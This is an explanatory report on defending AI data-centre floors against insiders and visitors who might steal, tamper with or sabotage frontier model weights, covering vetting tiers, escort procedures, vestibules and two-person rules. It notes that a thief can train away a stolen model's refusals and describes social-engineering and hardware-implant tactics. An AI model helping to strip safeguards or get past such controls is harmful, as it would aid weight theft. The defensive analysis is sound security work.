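# Insider and visitor controls on the floor of AI data centres

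## Who works near model weights and what they could do

Insider and visitor controls are the procedures a data centre's operator uses to limit what people with a legitimate reason to be inside can do to the machines. Banks and military sites have long used similar procedures. In AI data centres, they protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The weights are stored on machines that break, overheat and need replacing, so people have to enter the data hall, the room that holds the server racks, to deal with these problems. Discussions of threats to weights usually focus instead on hackers who come in over a network.

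### Weights as a physical object

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and they hold nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts for its report on securing model weights. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). These prices are dated, but training still costs far more than running a model, and a thief avoids the training cost. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, added that a developer's monitoring of its customers doesn't help once someone runs the model privately, and that a thief can train away the model's built-in refusals.

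A copy is small. Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each as one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Developers rarely publish parameter counts, so a trillion is a round figure, but RAND also estimated that frontier models take up terabytes. One ordinary server drive, which a technician can slide out by hand, holds that much.

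RAND treats the size of model weights as a help to the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. This is true over a network, where a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte per second. But a pocket-sized drive that writes one gigabyte per second can copy the same terabyte in about seventeen minutes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI data centres that face the most capable states, relies on a bandwidth cap around the "Weight Enclave", the isolated set of systems with direct access to protected weights. Transfers too big for the cap travel on encrypted physical media, so even this design requires someone to carry drives.

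The weights of one model exist in many places at once. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a storage zone of local disks, block storage, file storage and object storage, and a computing zone where accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) keep model parameters in their own fast memory. A drive keeps its contents when someone on the floor unplugs it, but accelerator memory normally does not. Operators also usually split a large model over several accelerators, so each one holds only part of it.

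Weights may also exist in copies that nobody planned to guard. RAND lists backups, research teams' local copies, and checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. A spare drive that was once used in a storage array may still hold data, and so may a failed drive, since a drive can be too unreliable for use but still readable. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the task force behind the draft standard, noted that weights were sometimes kept on researchers' laptops too, though she expected this to become less common. As it does, more of the risk shifts to the data hall.

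### Who comes onto the floor

Data centre operators often have relatively few of their own staff on site, according to *People risks for users*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) for organisations that use data centres. Clients' engineers, builders, auditors, and contractors who guard, clean and maintain the building also work there, and together they may outnumber the operator's staff.

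| Who | What brings them in | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's technicians | Failed parts, cabling, moving machines | The inside of servers, every day |
| Equipment vendors' engineers | Warranty repairs, firmware updates, new racks | The machines they service, with their own laptops and spare parts |
| Customers' engineers | Their own hardware in rented space | Their own racks, and sometimes the aisle beside someone else's |
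| Cooling, electrical and fire contractors | Leaks, inspections, tests of detectors | Coolant, power and sensors that the whole hall depends on |
| Cleaners | Dust and debris | Most of the room, often at quiet hours |
| Builders | Extensions and refits | Walls, ceilings and cable routes, with large tools and changing crews |
| Guards | Patrols, alarms, the front desk | Doors, keys and often the cameras |
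| Auditors and inspectors | Checks against a standard or contract | Sight of machines and records, seldom a reason to touch |

Job titles are a poor guide to risk. A vendor's engineer has the best excuse for opening a server, but a cleaner with no such excuse may be alone in the room. RAND notes that the service someone provides need not have anything to do with the sensitive system, as long as it gets them into the room. A cooling contractor can shut down a data hall without going near a server.

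### Insiders, willing and unwilling

NPSA defines an insider as anyone who uses, or intends to use, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. Contractors, business partners and customers can all be insiders. Some people join intending to do harm, while others form that intention after years of honest work or after their employment ends, which is why NPSA wants staff to be monitored continually as well as checked before hiring.

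A malicious insider acts for money, out of ideology or a grudge, or on behalf of a foreign intelligence service that placed them in the job. A coerced insider does the same things under threat. The two look alike on camera, and a defendant has an obvious reason to claim coercion.

A deceived worker has no bad purpose and so falls outside NPSA's definition, but the outcome can be as bad. RAND describes a $180 USB cable containing a hidden chip that lets an outsider control the connected computer remotely. A technician who takes one from the shelf of spare cables and plugs it in gives an attacker that control while doing their ordinary job. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that he had seen no reports of the cable's use in a real attack. A careless worker can cause a leak without any attacker. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held patrol schedules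 and camera locations. Screening for loyalty does little about either kind of worker, but rules about what people may carry, plug in or do alone can work on all four kinds.

Nevo also calculated how small doubts about individual employees add up. Suppose a company has 50 employees who can read the full weights, and it is 98% sure that each is honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% figure is invented, and people in one team are not really independent of each other, so the result is an illustration rather than a forecast.

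Nevo had researchers and engineers in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to everyone who enters a data centre. If 300 different people enter a hall in a year and each is 99.9% reliable, there is about a 26% chance that at least one is not. Most of the 300 have no permission to read any data, so a dishonest cleaner standing beside a machine would still have to find a way to get a usable copy of the weights. Floor controls are meant to make that harder, on the assumption that vetting will miss somebody.

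### Theft, tampering and sabotage

Someone who can touch weight hardware, meaning any machine, drive or accelerator that stores or processes weights, can do three kinds of harm.

Theft means removing a copy of the weights, either by taking the device that holds it or by copying from a running machine. Tampering means changing the equipment in a way that helps the attacker later. RAND warns in general terms that one visit can give an intruder lasting access, because the intruder can leave behind a device or program that captures passwords and keys when legitimate users next log in. The person on the floor does not need to see the weights. Tampering can also alter the model itself or the data that goes into it.

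Sabotage stops the machines or makes them work badly. Thiergart argues that the incentive for it grows as rivals draw level, because a state with a comparable model has less to gain from stealing one and more to gain from delaying its competitor, perhaps through faults so gradual that nobody suspects intent. This is a forecast about state behaviour, and no AI case supports it yet. Sabotage matters on the data centre floor because it requires the least of the person who commits it, who needs no keys, makes no copy and has nothing to carry past a guard.

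With encryption at rest, a drive stores scrambled data and the key is kept elsewhere, so a technician who steals only the drive cannot read it. If operators encrypt every drive and guard the keys well, floor staff can no longer obtain weights by the simplest method, which is taking a drive from a server or the scrap pile. A checkpoint forgotten on an unencrypted disk is still readable.

Encryption stops protecting the weights when the machine starts work, because an accelerator has to decrypt them to compute with them. RAND therefore concludes that encryption alone cannot keep data from an attacker with physical access, who can wait for a legitimate user to unlock it.

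Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor isolates a region of memory that the rest of the machine, including its administrator's software, cannot read. It also produces a cryptographic proof of which code it is running, which the key's owner can demand before releasing the key. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not ready for production, though its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step. By March 2026 commercial accelerators offered it, but with gaps. Thiergart and Tzfati's group points out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the memory isolation still depends on a protected area in the server's main processor. More important for the floor, the commercial vendors' threat models cover a hostile administrator working through software but exclude physical attacks, such as those by a technician who opens the server.

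Breaking into a chip is still hard. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations develop the skill to defeat purpose-built hardware protection, though capable states have it. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of people who could exploit brief unsupervised access to a server, but those who still could are the most dangerous. Neither technology prevents someone from cutting a coolant line.

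### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching Security Level. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely thwart OC3 attacks. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts. OC3 includes criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and OC5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare an OC5 effort to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, and in 2024 it considered that level out of reach.

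The scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND says that SL2's threat model leaves them out, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, and it is now eighteen months old. If she was right, most of the industry was then only reaching the first level that covers insiders.

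The classes also describe operations and their resources, regardless of the rank of the person who carries them out. A cleaner with a grudge belongs to OC3, but if an intelligence service pays that cleaner and supplies a device its engineers built, the cleaner is carrying out the last step of an OC5 operation.

### Two cases of entry through service work

RAND gives two historical examples of direct physical access. Later reporting has changed the details of both.

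The first case is the 2004 attempt to rob the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank. According to RAND, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type. *Mission Impossible at the Sumitomo Bank* (Warren and Streeter, 2005), an early press report, similarly described claims that cleaning staff had attached hardware bugs to the keyboard sockets of the bank's computers. But *Gang 'tried to steal £229m from bank'* (Hughes, 2009), a courtroom report on the criminal case, says a security guard named Kevin O'Donoghue let two Belgian-based hackers in at night in September 2004. The hackers installed software that captured usernames and passwords, came back on 1 October and tried to send £229 million abroad. Every transfer failed because they had filled in the payment details wrongly.

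The detective who led the investigation described how it was done in The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009). The logging program was a commercial product of the sort parents use to monitor their children, and virus scanners ignored it. Someone had turned down the sensitivity of the cameras so they did not record the trading floor. When colleagues challenged O'Donoghue about the visitors, he said the men had come for a card game.

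The corrected account is more worrying for a data centre than the janitor story because the insider, O'Donoghue, was a security supervisor, whom the bank relied on to notice strangers. Prosecutors said that he had tampered with the cameras himself. Colleagues challenged him but accepted his answer. Records including footage from the bank and the street, building entry logs and telephone data helped to convict him, but only after the event. Identifying the two hackers took about two more years. O'Donoghue told police that the gang had coerced him, and later pleaded guilty.

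RAND's other case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used from 2007 to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the software in. RAND relies on *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), which cites intelligence sources who described an Iranian engineer, recruited by the Dutch service AIVD, who got into Natanz as a mechanic for a front company. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) summarises a different account, published by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in January 2024, in which Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, installed equipment that contained the malware. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* identifies the author of the newspaper article as Huib Modderkolk, who also co-wrote the 2019 account. The identity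 and the method still rest on press reporting. Both accounts describe a technical worker who had a plausible job to do and was backed by a state.

### What has happened to AI weights so far

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a technician, cleaner, contractor or anyone else working on a data-hall floor stealing frontier weights. In 2024 RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the developer had already shared the files with outsiders.

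The closest recent insider case happened in an office. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that staff had found it plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The charge concerns the interception of conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights.

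Thieves are targeting AI data-centre hardware in transit. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, relays an NBC investigation that put losses at more than $100 million since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the car escorting a trailer bound for a data-centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, and $13 million of equipment disappeared. The thieves took these shipments, which were on their way to construction sites, for their resale value, and the reports don't mention model weights.

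The clean record is more reassuring about criminals than about intelligence services. A criminal who stole a frontier model would probably try to sell it or extort its owner, and either would tend to become public. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

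## Entry without an escort, and escorts for everyone else

A foreign intelligence service that wants to get into a data hall may send or recruit someone with a real job there, and guards who watch only for strangers will miss that person. Operators therefore allow entry without an escort only to people they have vetted who come in regularly. Everyone else has an escort, an authorised person who stays with them and watches what they do.

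### The access list

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US agencies use and many companies adopt. Under it, a site approves a list of people who may enter, issues them badges or other credentials, reviews the list at an interval it chooses, and removes people who no longer need access. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard as a set of additions to this catalogue.

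To earn a place on the list, a person should need to enter the data hall as well as be trustworthy. A separate RAND explainer on security clearances says that access to classified US information requires eligibility after a background investigation, a clearance from the sponsoring agency, and a validated need to know the particular information. A data hall can apply the same test. A researcher whom the company trusts with the full weights may never touch a server, and would then have no reason to be on the list. In the earlier example of 300 people who are each 99.9% reliable, cutting the list to 60 lowers the chance that at least one is unreliable from about 26% to about 6% (1 − 0.999^60).

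Sites can also grant access by role. This is an option in the older edition of the NIST catalogue reproduced on STIG Viewer, a website that republishes US defence security checklists. It saves paperwork because a new technician gets access to the same doors as the last one. But it gives people too much access when they change jobs and keep their old permissions, or when a role such as "facilities" grows to include people who need only the plant room.

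Guards and staff also have to know who may enter without an escort. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, has government bodies keep a list of people who may enter Top Secret areas alone. The GCSB says this saves staff from working out each time whether somebody needs an escort. People on the list must still be able to prove who they are at any time while inside.

Periodic review is the step most likely to become a formality. A manager receives forty names, recognises most of them and approves them all. The review works better if access expires unless someone renews it and gives a reason, and if the reviewer can see when each person last entered. Someone who has not entered for three months can go back to being escorted, though this means some waiting on the next visit.

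On the day someone leaves, security staff have to cancel the person's badge in every door system, collect their keys, change any code they knew and tell the guards. If the person is being dismissed, staff do this during the meeting, before the person can return to the floor. Contractors are harder to manage because a cleaning company, for example, may never tell the site that it has let someone go. NIST's catalogue has sites require outside employers to report such departures within a set time. Giving contractors badges that expire after a short period, such as a month, also limits the damage when an employer forgets to report a departure.

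### The SenL tiers

In the SL5 Standard, vetting for the list uses five Sensitivity Levels, a private-sector substitute for government clearances. They range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The company assigns a level to every position according to its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, and reviews each assignment once a year and whenever the job changes significantly.

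In the March 2026 draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The real SF-86 is the US government's questionnaire for national security positions, which covers topics such as past addresses, jobs, money, foreign contacts and drug use. The private version covers similar topics but relies on sources that a company can lawfully consult. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the person and their referees and checks what they say.

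| Tier | Screening | What the person agrees to | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | The same as SenL-1 | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-4 | Form and verified interviews | Also giving notice of travel, and accepting that some actions need two people's approval | Between 18 and 13 months |
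| SenL-5 | Form and verified interviews | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

These intervals are short by government standards. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees clearances for US contractors, requires a new questionnaire every five years, according to its *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance*. But the government also runs automated checks on cleared people between questionnaires, using records that a company can't see.

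The five-month difference between the top and bottom tiers' screening intervals matters less than it seems to. If a person's circumstances change at a random moment, through a gambling debt or an approach from a foreign official, the next screening comes on average nine months later at SenL-1 and six and a half months later at SenL-5. Either delay is long enough for someone to copy a drive. The draft therefore adds monitoring that intensifies with each tier, and a new screening when the monitoring finds something worrying or when a person moves to a job in a higher tier. While vetting is under way, provisional access requires extra safeguards, the obvious one being an escort.

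### The rule for Red Zones

A Red Zone is a hardened area where a company may store or process protected information, which in practice includes the data hall. Control PE-2(3) of the SL5 Standard allows only SenL-5 holders to enter one without an escort and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone below that level, and the site must log everything that happens. The escort rule expressly covers vendors and SenL-4 holders, so an employee who has passed the same kinds of interview as the escort still can't enter without one.

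This requirement is strict and labour-intensive. Keeping one SenL-5 escort available around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness or training. A large hall where parts fail every day would need several escorts at once.

The operator can cut that number by giving its regular technicians SenL-5, but then the most trusted group, which the draft describes in terms of custodians of weights, would also include people who do routine maintenance such as replacing fans. One solution is to separate the vetting from the permissions that usually come with it, so that a technician could pass the SenL-5 checks and enter alone but have no login that reads weights. The public draft does not spell out this arrangement, though it would fit the principle that people should have only the access they need.

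### Whether a company can vet well enough

The SL5 Standard expresses doubt that private vetting can meet the threat it addresses. It calls its SenL tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but also calls private vetting inherently limited. The first question in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* is whether companies can handle vetting alone or need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority. By June 2026 the task force's *Personnel Screening*, the web edition of the relevant control, had replaced the description of the form and interviews with two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides, and the other is SenL, which companies can start without the government. The task force considers the partnership stronger.

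The background checks most technology companies buy typically confirm past employment and look for criminal records, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They don't reveal whether someone is in contact with a foreign intelligence service or is open to blackmail over money. Government investigators can look into finances, foreign travel and personal contacts in far more depth. Lying to them can also be a crime, while someone who lies on a company's form usually risks only the job.

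Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote US technology jobs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The first case is less worrying for a data hall, where technicians have to appear in person and match their identity documents. The second is more relevant because the engineer was employed under a real name.

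Government vetting fails too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects, and outside the top ten for importance. That seems about right for the floor, where better vetting would keep out some of the people who should not be there, but not all of them.

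### Legal limits in California and Illinois

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, obtain written permission, and let the person request a copy of the findings. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

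The law allows background checks. The right that Lyons objects to may be the only way for an engineer to find out that an investigator has confused them with someone else, or marked them down for having a cousin in Shanghai. Lyons's objection is strongest for the few jobs where the report might show a real agent how much the company knows.

The SL5 Task Force is also unsure how much monitoring the law allows in California and Illinois. California's privacy law gives employees rights over the personal data that large employers hold about them. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and consent before a company collects fingerprints or scans of the face, hand or iris, and people can sue over violations. The Illinois law affects entry too, since many secure sites use a fingerprint or iris as one of the checks on entry. An operator can comply by collecting consent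 in advance, but it also needs another way to check contractors who refuse, such as a code and a guard who checks their face by eye.

Screening foreign nationals is a further problem. The SL5 Task Force has not settled how to vet people whose records are in other countries, and US clearances are normally open only to citizens. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and equipment vendors also send engineers from abroad.

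### The proposed government route

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the US government could help. It could extend clearances to people in sensitive jobs at AI companies, or it could run parts of the clearance process, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

The second option suits a data hall better. An ordinary clearance requires a government sponsor and a need for classified information, and a server technician in a commercial data centre usually has neither, because model weights aren't classified. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government keep any secret findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. It also proposes that Congress override the California procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Both ideas would ease Lyons's problem, but they would also make it harder for a worker to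 challenge a mistake. An appeal to someone who can see the file would therefore matter more.

In June 2026 the route gained some official backing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting" and improving physical security for data centres. The memorandum does not oblige any agency to vet anyone, and it creates no new legal power over state employment law. It also does not specify which jobs would qualify, so it is unclear whether vetting help would extend beyond researchers to workers such as cooling contractors.

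### An escorted visit, step by step

Suppose a vendor's engineer is coming to replace a leaking valve in the cooling equipment beside a row of servers. A careful site would handle the visit roughly as follows.

1. A member of staff, the sponsor, files a request before the day. It names the engineer, the employer, the machine and the hours, and refers to the work order, the approved record of the job. Somebody rings the vendor to confirm, using a number already on file, since an impostor's paperwork will carry the impostor's number.
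2. At reception, a guard compares the engineer's face with an identity document and the document with the request. NIST's catalogue includes an optional rule that visitors show two forms of identification.
3. The escort briefs the engineer on where to go, what to leave alone and what to do in a fire. The engineer also learns that the escort can stop the work at any point, and signs to confirm it. The signature won't deter a spy, but it takes away the excuse of not having known.
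4. The engineer gets a badge that looks unlike a staff badge and opens no doors. At SLAC, a US particle physics laboratory, the temporary badge is red and carries the words "ESCORT REQUIRED", the person's name and an expiry date. Anyone who sees a red badge on its own in a corridor knows that something is wrong.
5. Before the engineer arrives on the floor, staff there clear it. Classified sites put papers away, cover screens and status boards, and stop talking about work. In a data hall, that means locking neighbouring racks, switching off consoles and removing loose drives from benches.
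6. After a check of belongings, the engineer and escort go in through a vestibule, a small space between two doors that never open together.
7. On the floor, the escort keeps the engineer's hands in view as well as the engineer. Someone standing in the next aisle can truthfully claim to have been "with" a visitor and still have missed a device going into a port.
8. If the escort has to leave, the replacement comes to the work, and the first escort stays until the handover is complete. They agree on how many visitors there are, which steps remain and whether anything odd has happened. A visitor who needs the toilet takes the escort along or leaves the floor.
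9. At the end, the escort checks that the right panels are closed and that nothing extra remains in the machine. The guard then takes back the badge and confirms that everyone who came in has gone out.
10. The site completes the visitor record.

The record should hold the visitor's name and employer, the identity document, the purpose, the times of entry and exit, and the names of the sponsor and every escort. CSF Tools' *3.10*, a copy of NIST's physical protection rules for sensitive but unclassified information, allows handwritten logs, automatic logs or both. Automatic logs are easier to search and harder to fill in afterwards from memory. A handwritten book on the front desk also lets every visitor read who came before, so a patient attacker could learn which cooling company visits and how often.

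Recording a visit takes a few minutes. Escorting the visitor takes much longer, and work is delayed when no escort is free. A two-hour repair can easily occupy an escort for half a day, including the briefing, waiting and checks. This creates pressure to put regular vendors on the unescorted list. A site that does this should at least vet them to the same standard as its staff.

### NIST's rules and those of classified sites

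NIST's catalogue calls for escorts but lets each site decide when to require them. PE-2(3), the control on unescorted access, is optional and appears in none of NIST's three standard baselines. A site that adopts it can choose to require a clearance, a formal authorisation or just a need for access. A company can therefore follow the catalogue and still let a well-known vendor walk the floor alone.

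Classified sites have less discretion over who enters alone. The GCSB's rules for Top Secret areas require anyone who does so to have both a clearance and a briefing. Classified sites also differ in who checks the arrangement.

| | NIST SP 800-53 | Classified sites | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter alone | People on the site's own list | People with the right clearance and briefing | SenL-5 holders |
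| Who needs an escort | Visitors, in circumstances the site defines | Anyone without the clearance | Everyone below SenL-5, vendors included |
| Who may act as escort | Someone the site authorises | Someone cleared for the area | A SenL-5 holder |
| Who approves the room | Depends on the programme that applies the rules | A government authority | The company's security chief or site manager |

One of NIST's less prominent controls requires unescorted maintenance workers to have access authorisation if they work physically close to a computer system, even when their job has nothing to do with it. The Aerospace Corporation reproduces this control in a catalogue for space systems. It covers electricians and the people who service the air handlers, who are easy to overlook because their work doesn't involve the servers.

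### What makes an escort useful

An escort who doesn't understand the work can stop a visitor from wandering off, but can't do much else. SLAC requires escorts to be trained for the area they enter. That is sensible for radiation safety, but escorts in a data hall need more specific knowledge. If an engineer connects a laptop to a server's management port, the escort has to know whether the repair requires it.

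Few people know every machine that well, but someone who does can write a short list for the escort before the visit. The list gives the machine's serial number, the panels the engineer will open, the ports the engineer will use, and the parts that will go in and come out. The escort then only has to notice if the engineer opens a panel that isn't on the list. Repairs often depart from the plan, and when one does, the escort should call the person who wrote the list and get the change approved before the work continues.

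Escorts with the most expertise are best able to recognise tampering, but also to carry it out or help a visitor do it. A corrupt escort can also blame the visitor. Assigning escorts shortly before a visit makes it harder for them and the visitor to plan together.

The escort must have no other task. Technicians are the natural choice, but they also have a queue of failed parts to deal with, and an escort who brings a laptop to catch up on tickets will miss things. Even without distractions, it is hard to stay attentive while watching someone tighten bolts for three hours, which is reason enough to have relief escorts for long jobs.

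PE-2(3) sets no limit on how many visitors one escort may take. Each site has to choose its own limit, and the layout of the floor matters more than any fixed number. Server racks are taller than most people and stand in rows, so an escort at the front of a rack can't see someone working at the back. Two visitors on opposite sides of a rack therefore need two escorts, though one escort may be enough for four visitors at a single open bench. With a limit of three visitors per escort, a crew of ten would need four escorts, but if the crew splits up, each group needs its own escort regardless of the limit.

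Finally, an escort must be able to stop the work without being penalized. This is hard when a vendor's senior engineer is telling a junior employee that every hour of delay leaves expensive machines idle. The colleagues who accepted the card-game story at Sumitomo needed someone to call who would not take a security supervisor's word for it. Escorts are more likely to stop work over a real problem if managers thank them for false alarms, even costly ones.

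### Vestibules and tailgating

Tailgating means following an authorised person through a door. The SL5 Standard calls for vestibules at every entry and exit of a Red Zone, with interlocking doors, more than one identity check and sensors that detect a second person. The second door opens only after the first has closed and the system has checked who is inside and that they are alone. A borrowed badge fails if the vestibule also checks a fingerprint or face. In the Google case, prosecutors alleged that a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge at an office entrance to hide that the engineer was in China, which works wherever the door checks only the card.

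A vestibule that admits one person at a time makes escorted visits awkward, because whoever goes first, the visitor is briefly alone on one side. The site can station another authorised person there, or have a guard switch the vestibule to admit two. The guard then has to watch carefully, because the sensor is no longer counting people. Server racks don't fit through most vestibules, so sites also need a loading door. It needs to be controlled as carefully as the main entrance, because people can bypass the vestibule if someone wedges it open.

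Companies hire physical penetration testers to try to get into their buildings and report how they did it. The testers tend to describe relying on people's ordinary manners more than on breaking locks. Employees hold doors for people who are carrying things. A person with tools, a high-visibility jacket and a believable reason to be there gets fewer questions than a person in a suit. Receptionists let visitors in when they name an employee, without calling that employee to check. Once inside, testers often find that an escort leaves them alone to take a call or fetch something, assuming the front desk has already checked them.

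These accounts don't provide a reliable success rate, because testers like to publish the jobs that went well and many of those jobs were in offices, where people expect to hold doors. A guarded data hall with vestibules should be much harder to enter. But the failures still matter for escorts, because a vestibule only stops people who haven't been invited in. A tester who has persuaded a sponsor to file a request goes through it as an approved visitor.

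Operators can run smaller tests themselves. A colleague wearing a visitor's badge can stand alone in a corridor while someone times how long it takes for anyone to question them. A cooperating vendor can open a panel that isn't on the list to see whether the escort steps in. Repeating these tests lets a site measure how well its own escorts perform, which is more useful than a tester's best anecdote.

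### Emergency crews

When a technician collapses on the floor, paramedics must go in at once, even if that breaks the normal security rules, and the site's plan has to allow for this. Classified sites usually admit the crew whatever their clearance, escort them as far as circumstances permit, and deal afterwards with anything they may have seen. Data centre staff can do the same. One person meets the crew and takes them by the shortest route, while others lock nearby racks if they can do so safely. Afterwards, staff count everyone out, note the names and the vehicle, and inspect the machines along the route.

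Someone could abuse unescorted entry by staging an emergency. Once an ambulance crew is inside, the site can call the ambulance service to confirm that it sent them, so the check delays nobody. Responders who come because an alarm has gone off pose the same problem.

Labelling the area in advance also helps. STIG Viewer's *Restricted Area and Controlled Area Designation of Areas Housing Critical Information System* (2026), an item from a US defence checklist, warns that critical rooms not designated as restricted may get too little protection during an emergency. Missing signs may also lead visitors to enter by mistake. A sign does show a thief which room is critical, but a thief with inside help would already know.

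### Construction

A data hall under construction contains no weights to steal, so there is little reason to escort hundreds of workers. The danger is that a worker could leave a device in a ceiling, or a gap around a cable duct that later lets someone get past the vestibule. In 1985 the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow after it found that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices throughout the structure, some inside concrete parts made off site.

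US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence require a security plan for the construction itself. On higher-risk projects, specialists watch the builders and inspect materials. This costs less than an escort for every worker because it concentrates on the walls, ducts and cable routes that nobody will be able to examine once the room is finished. Before the first hardware that will hold model weights arrives, the operator should inspect the room, change every temporary lock and code, cancel the builders' badges and create a new access list from scratch.

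Extensions to a working hall are harder because the builders are on site at the same time as the model weights. A solid temporary wall and a separate entrance keep the crew outside the protected area, which removes the need for most escorts. The wall has to reach the structural floor and ceiling, because data halls often have cable space below a raised floor or above a false ceiling, and someone could use that space to get past a wall that stops at the tiles.

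For classified rooms, a government authority then decides whether the room is fit for use. Under the SL5 Standard, the company's own security chief or site manager decides, and the task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The company has a reason to approve the room quickly, because it will have racks waiting in a warehouse and a training run behind schedule.

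## Two-person integrity for work on racks

Nobody watches a visitor's escort or a technician whom the site trusts to enter alone. If vetting has missed a dishonest person in either job, that person can work on the machines unobserved. Two-person integrity requires two authorised people to be present for sensitive work, each able to notice a wrong act by the other. A dishonest technician then has to recruit, deceive or evade a colleague who understands the job.

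### From nuclear weapons to server rooms

The two-person rule is best known from nuclear weapons. President and the Bomb's reference page *Two-man rule* describes how hardware enforces it in American missile silos, where the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Maintenance on the weapons is closer to data centre work, and there the rule depends on people. The U.S. Air Force has units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must belong to a personnel reliability programme, have safety training, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

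Military users of cryptographic keys adopted the same idea. A spy who copies a key can read messages without breaking the cipher, and the owner still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. The US military has two people present whenever anyone handles its most sensitive keys. It stores these keys in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody knows both combinations. Model weights resemble keys more than warheads because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

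The US Department of Energy (2011), which builds the country's warheads and stores nuclear material, set out practical conditions for two-person work in a technical standard. Both people must have a clear view of each other, the material, or both, and be positioned to reliably detect a wrong procedure. They must be trained for the task and have no conflicting duties, so a guard should not witness a technician's work. The site must also be able to detect an authorised person entering alone.

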